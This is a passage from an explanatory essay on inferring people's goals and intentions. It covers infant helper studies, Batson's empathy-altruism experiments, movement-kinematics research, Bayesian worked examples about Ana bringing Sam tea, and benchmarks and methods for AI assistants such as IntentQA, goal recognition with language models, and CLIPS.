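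An infant could make this choice from movement alone, without judging goals, for example because she likes things that push upward. In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have liked the shape they associated with bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, infants in their study preferred the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues replied that the climber's eyes in the new films did not point up the hill, which made its goal unclear.

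A later experiment was better suited to separating goals from movements. Ten-month-olds watched a puppet repeatedly choose one toy over another. Two other puppets then each opened a door, one letting the first puppet reach the toy it had chosen and the other letting it reach the other toy. Both made the same movement, but infants preferred the one that gave access to the chosen toy. They showed this preference only if the two door-opening puppets had seen the earlier choices.

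*Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a joint replication of the original hill experiment, with results from 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months at 37 laboratories. About 49 percent of the infants who saw the climber chose the helper. Other infants saw the shapes push an object that had no eyes and made no attempt to climb, and about 56 percent of them chose the shape that pushed it upward. Neither figure differed significantly from the 50 percent expected by chance.

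The replication is much stronger evidence than the original study of 28 infants. It suggests that the preference for the helper in the hill experiment is absent, weaker than the first results suggested, or slower to develop. The replication did not repeat the experiment with the doors, and an infant might recognize help without preferring the helper. But the early studies no longer give good reason to think that infants recognize helping in simple displays in their first year. The evidence from the maze experiment with adults does not depend on those studies.

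### Five cups of tea

Suppose a learner has seen Ana bring Sam tea on five afternoons and considers two reward functions for her. One gives her a point for *tea on Sam's table*, and the other for *Sam getting what he wants*. Sam wanted tea on all five afternoons, so both predicted her behavior equally well. If the learner initially gave each a probability of 0.5, those probabilities haven't changed.

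On the sixth afternoon, Sam tells Ana that he would like coffee, and tea and coffee are both ready in the kitchen. If she wants tea on his table, she will bring tea with probability 0.9 and coffee with probability 0.1. If she wants him to have what he wants, these probabilities are reversed. She brings coffee, so the probability that she wants Sam to have what he wants rises to 0.9.

The learner can make some progress even if it didn't hear what Sam said. Suppose it assigns an 80 percent chance to Sam wanting tea again and a 20 percent chance to him wanting coffee, but assumes that Ana knows which he wanted. When she comes in with coffee, it has four combinations to consider.

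| Ana's goal | What Sam wants | Probability beforehand | Probability that she brings coffee | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea on Sam's table | Tea | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Tea on Sam's table | Coffee | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Sam gets what he wants | Tea | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Sam gets what he wants | Coffee | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The last two rows sum to the probability that Ana wants Sam to have what he wants, which has risen from 0.5 to 0.72. The two coffee rows sum to the probability that Sam wanted coffee, which has risen from 0.2 to 0.56. The cup is therefore evidence about both people. Similarly, the inverse planning model in the maze had to infer the Small agent's goal to determine whether the Large agent was helping.

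### When Sam is mistaken

So far, what Sam asks for and what he wants have been the same. Now suppose he has to finish a report tonight and asks Ana for tea from the blue tin because he thinks it will keep him awake. That tea is decaffeinated. Ana may want to give Sam whatever he asks for, or she may want to help him stay awake. What she does depends on her goal and on what she knows about the tin.

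| Ana's goal | She thinks the blue tin has caffeine | She knows it is decaffeinated |
|---|---|---|
| Give Sam what he asks for | Brings tea from the blue tin | Brings tea from the blue tin |
| Help Sam stay awake | Brings tea from the blue tin | Brings something stronger, or tells him about the tin |

Ana's behavior differs in only one of the four cases. If she brings the decaffeinated tea from the blue tin, she may be doing as Sam said, or she may be trying to keep him awake and making the same mistake he did. Suppose the learner gives each goal a probability of 0.5, thinks Ana is equally likely to know or not know that the tea is decaffeinated, and expects her to follow the table with probability 0.9. Seeing her bring this tea then raises the probability that she only wants to do as he asks from 0.5 to 0.64. If the learner had been sure that she knew, it would have risen to 0.9.

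The maze experiment left out such cases. Ullman and colleagues assume that their agents know how the environment really works, and they told participants that the agents knew where everything was. They call this a simplification. To handle the blue tin example, a learner would need to infer each person's construal, as Rane and colleagues did for their travelers, and also what Ana thinks Sam's construal is.

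Even if Ana knows the tea in the blue tin is decaffeinated, she can go wrong by acting on her own view of what Sam wants. If she brings him strong coffee without a word, he may dislike coffee, or he may have asked for the blue tin partly because his doctor warned him about caffeine. She can avoid this mistake by telling him the tea is decaffeinated. If he then asks for the black tea, he wanted to stay awake. If he still wants the blue tin, he had another reason, and bringing it helps him after all. Telling him helps, just as carrying a cup did on other afternoons, but a learner that represents only cups will record that Ana did nothing.

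### For Sam's sake?

Even if Ana passes every test so far and brings Sam whatever will serve his goal, she may not be doing it for his sake. She may enjoy being thanked, or find it unpleasant to watch him struggle. Her reward would then depend on Sam's success only because it brings her thanks or spares her that discomfort.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define *altruism* as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare, and *egoism* as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase one's own. An altruist may feel better after helping, but the good feeling is a side effect, whereas an egoist increases the other person's welfare as a means to her own. One person can have both kinds of motive at once, and some motives, such as wanting to uphold a principle of justice, are neither altruistic nor egoistic.

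They think that people identify ultimate goals all the time, and give the example of Frank, whose colleague Suzie is suddenly attentive to him. Frank is rich and Suzie loves music, so he wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then Suzie's father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank can now be fairly sure that she wanted to go to the concert, because the tickets happened to provide a counterfactual test of whether she would still choose his company if she didn't need him to take her.

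C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, had been running tests of this kind since 1981. He proposed that *empathy*, meaning feelings such as sympathy and compassion for a person in need, produces altruistic motivation. The obvious rival explanation was that people help to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer. If so, leaving would serve them just as well as helping, even though it does nothing for the victim.

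In the first experiment, 44 female students watched a videotape of an actress called Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks and find them very hard to bear. The students thought they were watching her live. Each student then had the chance to take the remaining shocks in her place. Half knew that if they refused, they would have to keep watching, and the other half knew they would see no more. Batson and his colleagues also led half the students to believe that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, expecting this to increase empathy. The table shows how many offered to take the shocks.

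| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

If every student helped in order to end her own discomfort, an easy exit should have reduced helping in both rows. It reduced helping only when Elaine seemed different. Each cell had only 11 students, so a single student accounts for 9 percentage points, but Batson and Shaw report that more than half a dozen experiments with this design gave the same pattern. A student who leaves the room may still think about Elaine, so the exit was perhaps not as easy as it looked. Two later experiments varied how easily people could escape the thought as well as the sight of the victim, and people who felt empathy still helped more than others when this escape was easy.

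People might also help to avoid guilt. To test this, Batson and his colleagues told students that they could take a victim's shocks only if they first passed a qualifying task. Some students heard that most people fail this task. Anyone who only wanted a clear conscience could then volunteer, make little effort, and fail without blame. Students who felt little empathy did worse when they thought the task was hard than when they thought it was easy. Those who felt more empathy did better when they thought it was hard, as they would if they wanted to take the shocks.

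If people help because they want praise or pride, they should be disappointed when someone else solves the problem first. In another experiment, students expected to save a person from shocks, but half of them then learned that they would not get the chance. Those who felt empathy were in a better mood when the person escaped the shocks, whether or not they had prevented the shocks themselves.

### Cialdini's two objections

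Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, offered a subtler egoistic explanation in 1987. He proposed that feeling empathy for someone who is suffering makes people sad, and that adults have learned that helping cheers them up. On this account, an easy exit would not matter much, because people would still be sad after leaving. Some evidence already linked mood to helping. In one experiment, participants took a placebo that some of them believed would keep their mood from changing for a while. Sad participants helped more than others only if they thought their mood could still improve.

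Cialdini's explanation predicts that people who feel empathy will lose their extra motive to help if they expect something else to cheer them up. In 1989, Batson and his colleagues told some participants to expect such an experience whether or not they helped. In two studies, one involving electric shocks and one involving a young woman raising her orphaned brother and sister, those who felt more empathy still helped more. Mark Schaller and Cialdini had run a similar study in 1988 and claimed that it supported Cialdini's explanation, though they admitted that their evidence was weak. Batson and Shaw also argue that a distraction affected the results of Cialdini's original experiments. They conclude that his explanation is probably wrong, but acknowledge that they may be mistaken.

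Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) then made a different argument in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship When One Into One Equals Oneness*. They argued that people partly locate their sense of self in those they are close to. The conditions that produce empathy also produce this feeling of overlap, and in their data empathy no longer predicted helping once they accounted for the overlap. If Ana sees something of herself in Sam, helping him is not entirely selfless. Batson and his colleagues responded the same year with experiments in which they found no sign that this overlap explained the extra help.

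The disagreement about overlap is partly about what to call selfish. If Ana counts Sam's welfare as her own, ρ is positive in her reward function whether or not psychologists call her motive selfish. The earlier rival explanations differ more clearly in their predictions. Suppose Sam is tired and miserable at his desk and wants coffee, and Ana could fetch it with little effort. The table shows what we would expect her to do or feel if she had only one motive.

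| What Ana ultimately wants | She could go home and forget about him | Nobody would know who brought it | Something else will soon cheer her up | A colleague brings it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam to be better off | Brings it | Brings it | Brings it | Is pleased |
| To end her distress at seeing him | Goes home | Brings it | Brings it | Is relieved |
| Praise | Brings it | Doesn't bother | Brings it | Is disappointed |
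| To lift her own low mood | Brings it | Brings it | Doesn't bother | Still feels low |

If Ana had no way to leave, everyone saw her, and nobody else was in the kitchen on each of five afternoons, her behavior would fit all four rows. The experiments make the first row more plausible than many psychologists once thought, at least for people who feel empathy. But like the experiments on promises, they compare groups, so they can't show which row applies to Ana today.

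### Machines that try to help

A machine assistant designed to help a user is in Ana's position, because it has to work out what the user wants. Designers often describe this situation as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share one reward function but only the person knows what it is. The machine's reward is then the user's reward, as in the formula for Ana with ρ set to 1 and little or no weight on the helper's own costs.

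In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant called AssistanceZero for such a game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The assistant had to infer which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures a user was building, and help to build it. It planned ahead using a neural network's predictions of the user's next moves and the reward. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and in a study with human players it significantly reduced the number of moves they had to make. This is an advance on a maze with a flower and a tree, but a goal in this game is still an arrangement of blocks, so the assistant doesn't have to infer what a house is for or whether the user is mistaken in wanting it.

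Goals in daily life are harder to list. WAGIBench, a 2025 test for assistants built into wearable devices such as smart glasses, contains 29 hours of recordings from 348 people, each labeled with the wearer's actual goal. Choosing the goal from a short list, people were right 93 percent of the time and the best model 84 percent. When models had to propose the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55 percent of the time. A list of options makes the task much easier by narrowing the possible goals, as the labeled goals did for people watching dots in a maze.

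An assistant can also use what the user says. One method assumes that the user has in mind a plan that divides the work between her and the assistant. The assistant considers many such plans, uses a language model to estimate how likely the user's words would be under each, and combines these estimates with evidence from her actions. If she is laying the table for six and says "Can you get the other ones?", the assistant can infer that she means plates and how many she needs. But if every plan it considers assumes that the user knows what is in the cupboard, it cannot allow for a user who doesn't know, so it will bring Sam the decaffeinated tea.

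It could ask him instead, though the language models of 2025 were not good at this. Cheng Qian and colleagues tested them with UserBench, in which a simulated user planning a trip starts with a vague request and gradually reveals preferences. On average, the models' final answers met all of the user's wishes only 20 percent of the time, and even the best models discovered fewer than 30 percent of the preferences by asking. Newer models may well do better. But the simulated users had fixed preferences, so a high score would not show that an assistant can help someone like Sam, who may be wrong about the tea and may not have decided what he wants.

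## How much of an intention observers can see

People can usually tell what someone nearby is doing without asking. In section 4 of *Intention*, Anscombe remarks that anyone who wants to say something true about a man's intentions has a good chance of succeeding by reporting what the man is doing, as a witness would in court. The witness could make countless true statements about the man, but most of those that come to mind first will match what the man himself would say he was doing. Anscombe was sitting in a chair writing, for example, and any adult who walked in would have known this at once. If a visitor had to work this out with difficulty but immediately saw how she was affecting the room's acoustics, the two of them would find it hard to communicate.

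*The Motor Theory of Social Cognition* (2005), by the philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, criticizes the theory that we understand other people's intentions by simulating their movements in our own motor system. Jacob and Jeannerod imagine Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, the two personalities of one man in Robert Louis Stevenson's story, as a surgeon. By day he operates on anesthetized patients to cure them, and by night he makes the same cuts in conscious victims because he enjoys their pain. His hands move in the same way each time, so an observer who sees only the movements can't tell whether he wants to cure the person or cause pain.

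Anscombe's claim and Jacob and Jeannerod's can both be true. Anscombe claims only that an observer will get some of a person's intentions right, and "He is cutting someone open" correctly states one of the surgeon's intentions by day and by night. Jacob and Jeannerod expect the observer to miss his purpose in cutting, which comes later in the series of means and ends. Their observer also has less evidence, because he has only the movement to go on, while Anscombe's visitor sees the pen and paper and knows what writing is. In a real hospital, the presence of an anesthetist would reveal the surgeon's purpose.

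### Reaching for a bottle

Psychologists have tested how much a movement reveals about a person's intention by giving people different reasons to pick up the same object. *The visible face of intention* (2014) describes an early experiment in which people grasped a disk and then either fitted it carefully into place or threw it. Their hands spent longer slowing down when they were going to fit the disk into place. Since the disk and the surroundings stayed the same, the difference had to come from what they were about to do.

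Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to pour water into a small glass or to drink from the bottle. They tracked 20 markers on each person's hand with nine infrared cameras. They then calculated 16 measurements, such as the height of the wrist and the gap between thumb and finger, at ten points during the reach, ignoring everything after the hand closed on the bottle. A statistical classifier identified the intention correctly for 92.3 percent of the reaches when tested on data that had not been used to fit it.

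Other people then watched videos of the reaches and said whether the person was going to drink or pour, and how confident they were. Each video stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. The first 18 observers saw the 100 reaches that were most typical of their kind. Their average score was 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The score is the probability that an observer would give a randomly chosen drinking reach a more confident "drink" than a randomly chosen pouring reach.) Another 17 observers saw 256 reaches, typical or not, and were right 51.9 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The reaches therefore contained far more information than the observers used.

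Cavallo and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the first group's answers to find out what the observers did use. These observers tended to answer "drink" if the wrist was more than about 14 centimeters above the table when the reach was 70 percent complete, and "pour" if it was lower. The researchers then used the tree to pick 100 new reaches that people should find easy to read. The tree predicted 69.7 percent accuracy, and a third group was right 67.7 percent of the time.

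This is good evidence that people can use small differences in movement to recognize an intention, and the last experiment shows which differences they use. Cavallo and colleagues call their evidence conclusive. But the second group's performance is a better guide to how well people recognize intentions in the reaches they see at dinner, because nobody selects those reaches for being typical or easy to read.

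Later studies from this line of research report higher scores. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018), observers correctly identified 74 percent of reaches to drink and 73 percent of reaches to pour, about as many as a decision tree had predicted. *Kinematic priming of action predictions* (2023) compared people with an ideal observer that used all the information in each reach, and found that people used most of it. Some people's reaches are also harder to read than others', according to *Doing It Your Way* (2016). De Marco, Scalona and colleagues found in *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding* (2020) that observers do better when the actor moves as they themselves would.

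### Across the table

The bottle videos showed little more than an arm and a bottle from the side. For *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) filmed four actors from across a table, roughly as a dinner guest would see them. The actors picked up a cup either to drink from it or to move it. Observers could see the whole upper body except the eyes, which the actors hid under hats so that their gaze would not reveal their intention.

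In a laboratory test by Rutkowska and colleagues, 30 observers had a median score of 50.8 percent, which was only weak evidence that they could tell the reaches apart. The researchers then registered their prediction in advance and repeated the test online with 49 people, who were right 46.9 percent of the time. This result was 25 times more likely if people were guessing than if they could do better than chance. Because the researchers did not measure the movements, they could not say whether the reaches lacked information about the intention or the observers missed it.

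The online average was about three standard errors below 50 percent, which would be odd if people were only guessing. Perhaps some of them noticed real differences and read them backwards. Arcuri, Ardizzi and Gallese (2025), in *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions*, found observers who did this. They showed 40 people videos of someone reaching for a wooden block, either to pass it to a partner or to place it on a stand. The average score was 0.54 on the same scale as before. Half of the observers did clearly better than chance and 13 were close to it, but seven consistently mistook each action for the other. These seven tended to take fast reaches as a sign of passing, but people reached more slowly when they were going to pass the block. A second group of 40 also saw the actor's face and did no better on average, although nobody in it consistently reversed the two actions.

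Even the successful observers may not have detected an intention to pass. People in the passing videos had a partner at the table, while people in the placing videos were alone. Having a partner there tended to slow people down whatever they were going to do with the block, so an observer could score well by detecting the effects of a partner's presence.

### The next movement and the further purpose

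Cavallo and colleagues introduce their experiment as a test of the assumption behind the surgeon example, that most movements fit many different intentions. But pouring and drinking require different movements after the reach. Someone who is going to drink has to bring the bottle to his mouth, so it helps to grasp it suitably from the start. His reach therefore carries information about what his body will do next. The surgeon makes the same cut for either purpose, so he has no such reason to prepare his hand differently.

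A closer test of the surgeon example would have everyone pour water and vary only the reason. One person might fill a glass for a guest, and another might fill the same glass to water a plant. As they reach for the bottle, both are about to tip it over the glass. A classifier might still tell them apart, perhaps because people move more carefully when a guest is watching, just as a sadist might cut more roughly than a surgeon. But an observer who relied on this difference would misjudge a careless host or a careful sadist. The link between drinking and bringing the bottle to the mouth is much more dependable, because nobody can drink from a bottle any other way.

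The grasping studies therefore suggest only that observers can sometimes tell from a movement alone what the next step in Anscombe's series is. At the pump, they might be able to tell from the man's grip that he is about to push the handle down, but the poison makes no difference to how he has to hold it. The experiments also made the task easier by giving observers only two answers to choose between.

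### What infants copy

Infants sometimes complete an action they have only seen someone fail to do. In 1995, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do things with unfamiliar objects. For example, the adult pulled at the ends of a toy dumbbell, but one hand slipped off and the dumbbell stayed in one piece. Most of the infants pulled the dumbbell apart when given it, and they completed such acts about as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made the same movements, with its pincers slipping off the end. Infants who watched the device were much less likely to pull the toy apart.

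Meltzoff concluded that infants of this age interpret people's actions in terms of what they are trying to do. If he is right, the infants were copying the adult's action under the description "pulling the toy apart", even though she had not pulled it apart. But the failed attempts also drew attention to the relevant parts of the toy. In 2002, Chi-Tai Huang, Cecilia Heyes and Tony Charman reported that infants also produced the intended results after displays that highlighted these parts without showing a failed attempt. An infant could therefore do well in Meltzoff's first experiment without recognizing an intention.

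In a 2002 study by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light box by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. She made the same movement for every infant, but for some her hands were resting on the table, and for others she was using both hands to hold a blanket around her shoulders. A week later, 69 percent of the infants who had seen her hands free switched on the light with their own heads, compared with 21 percent of those who had seen her hands occupied.

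The researchers proposed that infants expect people to act efficiently. If the woman's hands were busy, using her head was a sensible way to switch on the light, and the infants could get the same result with their own free hands. If her hands were free, she must have had a reason to use her head, so the infants copied her.

Other researchers have proposed simpler explanations. An infant who bends down to touch a box with her head needs to lean on her hands, and the woman with free hands had hers on the table in the same way. In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues tested 95 infants in five versions of the experiment and found that how closely the adult's movement matched something the infants could do themselves mattered more than how efficient it looked. In 2012, Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested that the blanket had distracted the infants. When they first let infants get used to seeing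 the adult in a blanket, the difference between the two groups disappeared.

These experiments make it doubtful that the infants in the original study were reasoning about efficiency. The reasoning that Gergely and his colleagues attributed to them is still sound, and an adult or a machine could use it.

### What else the actor could have done

Suppose a learner considers two goals for the woman at the light box, each with probability 0.5. She may want the light on by any convenient means, or she may want to switch it on with her head in particular. If she wants to use her head, she will do so with probability 0.95 whether or not her hands are free. If she only wants the light on, she will use her head with probability 0.05 when her hands are free, but 0.95 when they are occupied.

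| The woman's hands | Probability that she wants to use her head, before | Probability after she uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Occupied | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same movement is strong evidence in one case and no evidence in the other because its value as evidence depends on what else the woman could have done. The same was true of the dot that went around a wall when there was a gap in it. The learner also has to consider how the woman saw her situation. If she had forgotten that she could let go of the blanket with one hand, her movement would be no better evidence than if she had been unable to free a hand.

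Surroundings and history can narrow the possible goals before anyone moves. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IntentQA*, give the example of someone pointing at a cup. At a dining table, he probably wants a drink, but in front of a sink full of dirty cups, he probably wants someone to wash the cup. A person who reaches for a bottle next to a small child may just be moving it out of the child's reach.

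In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026) compared movement with the history of play in a live game. They had 38 pairs of people play 300 games of rock-paper-scissors while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists. From the swing of a player's wrist, a classifier could identify the coming move 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. But the best predictor of whether a player would win, ahead of every wrist measure, was how well her choice fitted a model that learned from earlier wins and losses. The comparison is indirect, because Keck and colleagues never asked players what they expected their opponents to do. Players of this game also have a reason to hide their intentions, which someone pouring a drink does not.

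### Questions about videos

A machine watching an ordinary video can see the surroundings as well as the movement. Li and colleagues' IntentQA test contains 16,297 questions about 4,303 videos of daily life. In a typical question, the machine has to choose the best of five explanations for why a man pointed at a screen, such as "to draw the child's attention". About a quarter of the questions are about what someone did before or after an action, rather than why they acted.

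The questions and correct answers came from NExT-QA, an earlier collection of annotated videos. Li and colleagues kept the questions about a physical action that a person visibly performs, and looked for cases where people do the same thing for different purposes. At least three annotators checked each question, and Li and colleagues kept it only if all three agreed that it met these conditions. No one asked the people in the videos what they had been doing.

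A model can sometimes pick the right answer without understanding the video, for example because the wrong answers are implausible. To make this harder, Li and colleagues built *contrast sets*, which replace one of the wrong answers with a slightly altered copy of the correct one. In the hardest set, a language model had replaced the verb with one of similar meaning. The best system in their study combined a video model, written descriptions of the scenes, and GPT-4.

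| Who answers | Original questions | With a similar verb |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| Best system, using GPT-4 | 64.8% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4 without the video | 54.6% | 54.0% |

GPT-4 did well for a model that had not seen any video, since guessing would give 20 percent. One question asks why a child put a spoon in his mouth, and a reader can answer "to eat" without knowing anything about him. Another asks about a girl who cried after taking off her sock. A language model without the video wrongly guessed that she did not want to give the sock to someone. In the video, she had just hit her foot on the floor.

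In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small video-language model on IntentQA's training questions. The model then chose the correct answer to 85.2 percent of the test questions, compared with the 78.5 percent that Li and colleagues reported for people. Part of this lead may come from the training, which covered about 12,000 questions selected in the same way as the test questions and so gave the model many chances to learn which kinds of answer the annotators preferred.

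Like the models tested on WAGIBench, IntentVLM does much worse when it has to describe the intention in its own words. It does this by proposing several goals and then selecting one. On a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, it scored 19 out of 100, slightly below the model it was built from, which had no training on IntentQA. The scores are low partly because the measure counts shared words, and "to quench his thirst" shares almost none with "to drink water".

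Rahimi and colleagues assume that the people in the videos are not deceiving anyone or pursuing goals they can't achieve, so they treat a person's goal and intention as the same thing. This assumption may be reasonable for someone making coffee in her kitchen, but it excludes a thief who empties a mailbox the way a helpful neighbor would, and a man who pumps water for the ghosts of his ancestors.

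### Goals given to a planner

Another kind of test starts with the goal, so no one has to find out what the actor wanted. A planner receives a goal, such as stacking certain blocks in order, and works out actions that will achieve it. The observer sees some of these actions and has to pick, from a list, the goal the planner was given.

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four language models goal recognition problems without examples or special training. The problems came from four settings, including stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck, and had about 14 possible goals on average. Each model received the rules of the setting, the starting position, the possible goals and the observed actions, and had to rate how likely each goal was. Its answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those it rated highest.

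For comparison, they used an older method based on *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. Nobody can put block C on block B, for instance, without at some point stacking C on B. The method scores each goal by the proportion of its landmarks seen so far:

score(G) = (landmarks of G among the observed actions) / (all landmarks of G)

The table shows how often each method was correct when it saw 10 percent, half or all of the actions.

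| | 10% of actions | 50% of actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

Given only a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, rated nearly five goals as equally likely on average, while the landmark method usually picked one. These ties make the model seem to do better than the landmark method when there is little evidence. Given every action, the model also usually picked one goal and was nearly always right.

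GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues infer that it was relying on general knowledge of which goals are likely and not updating on the actions. They caution that the models had to give their ratings before explaining them, so GPT-4o might have done better if it could have written out its reasoning first. Many of Qwen's failures were blank or garbled answers, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it can recognize goals. The study did not test people, so the scores can't be used to compare these models with them. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, and newer models may perform differently.

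### Whose description is correct?

In the planning problems, a correct answer identifies the planner's goal, because the planner had only one. But these problems also remove most of what makes people hard to understand. The list of options includes the goal in the same form the planner received it, and the planner had no further purpose in stacking the blocks.

The researchers in the grasping studies also did not have to infer their labels from the video. When they asked someone to drink from the bottle, they knew before he moved that he was reaching for it to drink. He may have had a further reason, such as earning a fee or helping a friend with her research, but the label does not depend on it.

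A correct answer on IntentQA is one that matches the annotators' answer. Anscombe's remark is a reason to think that this is often good enough. If a woman is pushing a stroller, the machine's answer will probably match both the annotators' and her own. The remark gives less support to an answer about why she is going to the park. That purpose is further along the series, and people who see her for a few seconds may all make the same wrong guess. IntentQA scores answers only against the annotators', so it would then mark the wrong guess correct and her real reason incorrect.

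A wrong answer can be just as hard to interpret. In one of the contrast sets, a girl puts her hands on the floor before she stands up. The correct answer is "support herself", and the altered copy is "balance herself". The system that Li and colleagues tested chose "balance herself" and was marked wrong, although the girl was very likely doing both and might have accepted either description. The altered answers also include "guide the plane" in place of "direct the plane". Replacing words with others chosen for their similar meaning does not guarantee that the new answer is false, which may be one reason people also did slightly worse on these questions.

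A fairer test would include people whose purposes most observers would not guess. Researchers could assign these purposes before filming, as they did with the bottle, and mix the videos with ordinary ones. One woman might point at a cup by the sink because she wants to borrow it, and another because she wants someone to wash it. A machine that always gave the most likely purpose would be right about the second woman but wrong about the first.

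## Asking people why they acted

The annotators of IntentQA had to guess why a man pointed at a screen, because nobody had asked him. An observer who can ask gets evidence that a recording lacks. When Ruth carries her ladder to Sam's house, she may be keeping a promise, helping with his gutters or clearing her garage, and the trip fits all three descriptions equally well. If she says "I promised him I'd bring it", she names one of them. Without her answer, the observer would have had to wait for a Saturday when the gutters were already clean and a neighbor had offered to take the ladder, and see whether she still carried it to Sam's.

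Ruth may be joking, being polite or fooling herself, so the learner shouldn't simply accept her answer as true. It can treat her answer like her actions, as evidence that is more probable under some goals than others.

### One goal, two kinds of evidence

If speech and movement both come from the same goal g, the learner can multiply their probabilities:

P(g | trajectory, words) ∝ P(g) × P(trajectory | g) × P(words | g)

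This assumes that, once we know Ruth's goal, knowing about her trip doesn't help us predict what she says, or vice versa. Suppose she says "Sam needs it for his gutters" as she sets out. She would very likely say this if she wanted to help with the gutters, and might occasionally say it if she didn't.

| Ruth's goal | Prior | Probability of the trip | Probability of her words | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
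| Keep her promise | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Help with the gutters | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Clear her garage | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The result depends on the column for Ruth's words. Someone getting rid of a ladder may prefer to sound helpful. If the learner thinks Ruth would mention the gutters half the time when she only wanted to clear her garage, the probability of the garage goal rises to 0.28 and that of the gutters goal falls to 0.58. If she would say the same thing whatever her goal, her words carry no information about it.

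### Keys, gems and forks

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine assistant that reasons in this way, using a method called CLIPS. Like the assistant that had to work out what "the other ones" were, this one assumes that the person has in mind a plan for both of them, here a joint policy π for reaching her goal g. It also assumes that when she speaks, she asks for or announces a few important moves from the next part of the plan. A language model estimates how likely her exact words would be if she had picked those moves.

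For someone watching the person and the assistant from outside, the posterior is

P(g, π | all that has happened) ∝ P(g, π) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) P(uₜ | sₜ, π) P(aₜʰ, aₜʳ | sₜ, π)

Here s is the state, u is what the person says (or her silence), aʰ is her move, and aʳ is the assistant's. Without a superscript, a stands for both moves together.

The assistant itself has to replace the last term with P(aₜʰ | sₜ, π), leaving out its own moves. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it would count this as evidence that the person's plan required it to, and conclude that she didn't need help.

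The first test was a puzzle in which a player wants one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. The second was a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but her request and the plates together imply three of each.

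The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal, over 30 gem problems and 25 household problems. The human figure comes from 100 people, who each judged 15 of the gem problems.

| Method | Gems | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, a model that accepts images | 0.29 | Not tested |
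| People | 0.67 | Not tested |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so the movements alone helped little. They helped much more once the assistant had also heard a request, because they showed which of several red keys the player meant. CLIPS could not have reached 1, because in some problems the goal was still uncertain with both kinds of evidence.

These tests suited the method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems themselves, the true goal was always on the assistant's list of possible goals, and the simulated player that the assistant helped followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes. The players also made requests rather than answering "Why?" When a player asks for the red key, which is a means, the assistant has to infer which gem the player wants. An answer such as "I want the yellow gem" would state the goal, and the assistant would have to work out the means.

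A robot needs to understand both why a person is acting and how they plan to achieve their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) studies what a robot can infer from actions alone, but suggests that people will often state a broad goal and let their later actions show how they plan to achieve it.

### A nudge and a sentence

Other researchers use words to find out which features a person cares about. Suppose a driver in a partly automated car turns the wheel slightly as the car approaches a traffic cone. The turn takes the car farther from both the cone and the middle of the lane. A system that learns only from the turn will treat both effects as the driver's goals.

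Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the nudge with whatever the driver says. A language model reads the sentence and estimates which features it concerns, how their weights in the reward function should change, and how clear the sentence was. The learner then updates each weight separately:

new weight = old weight + (σ² ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

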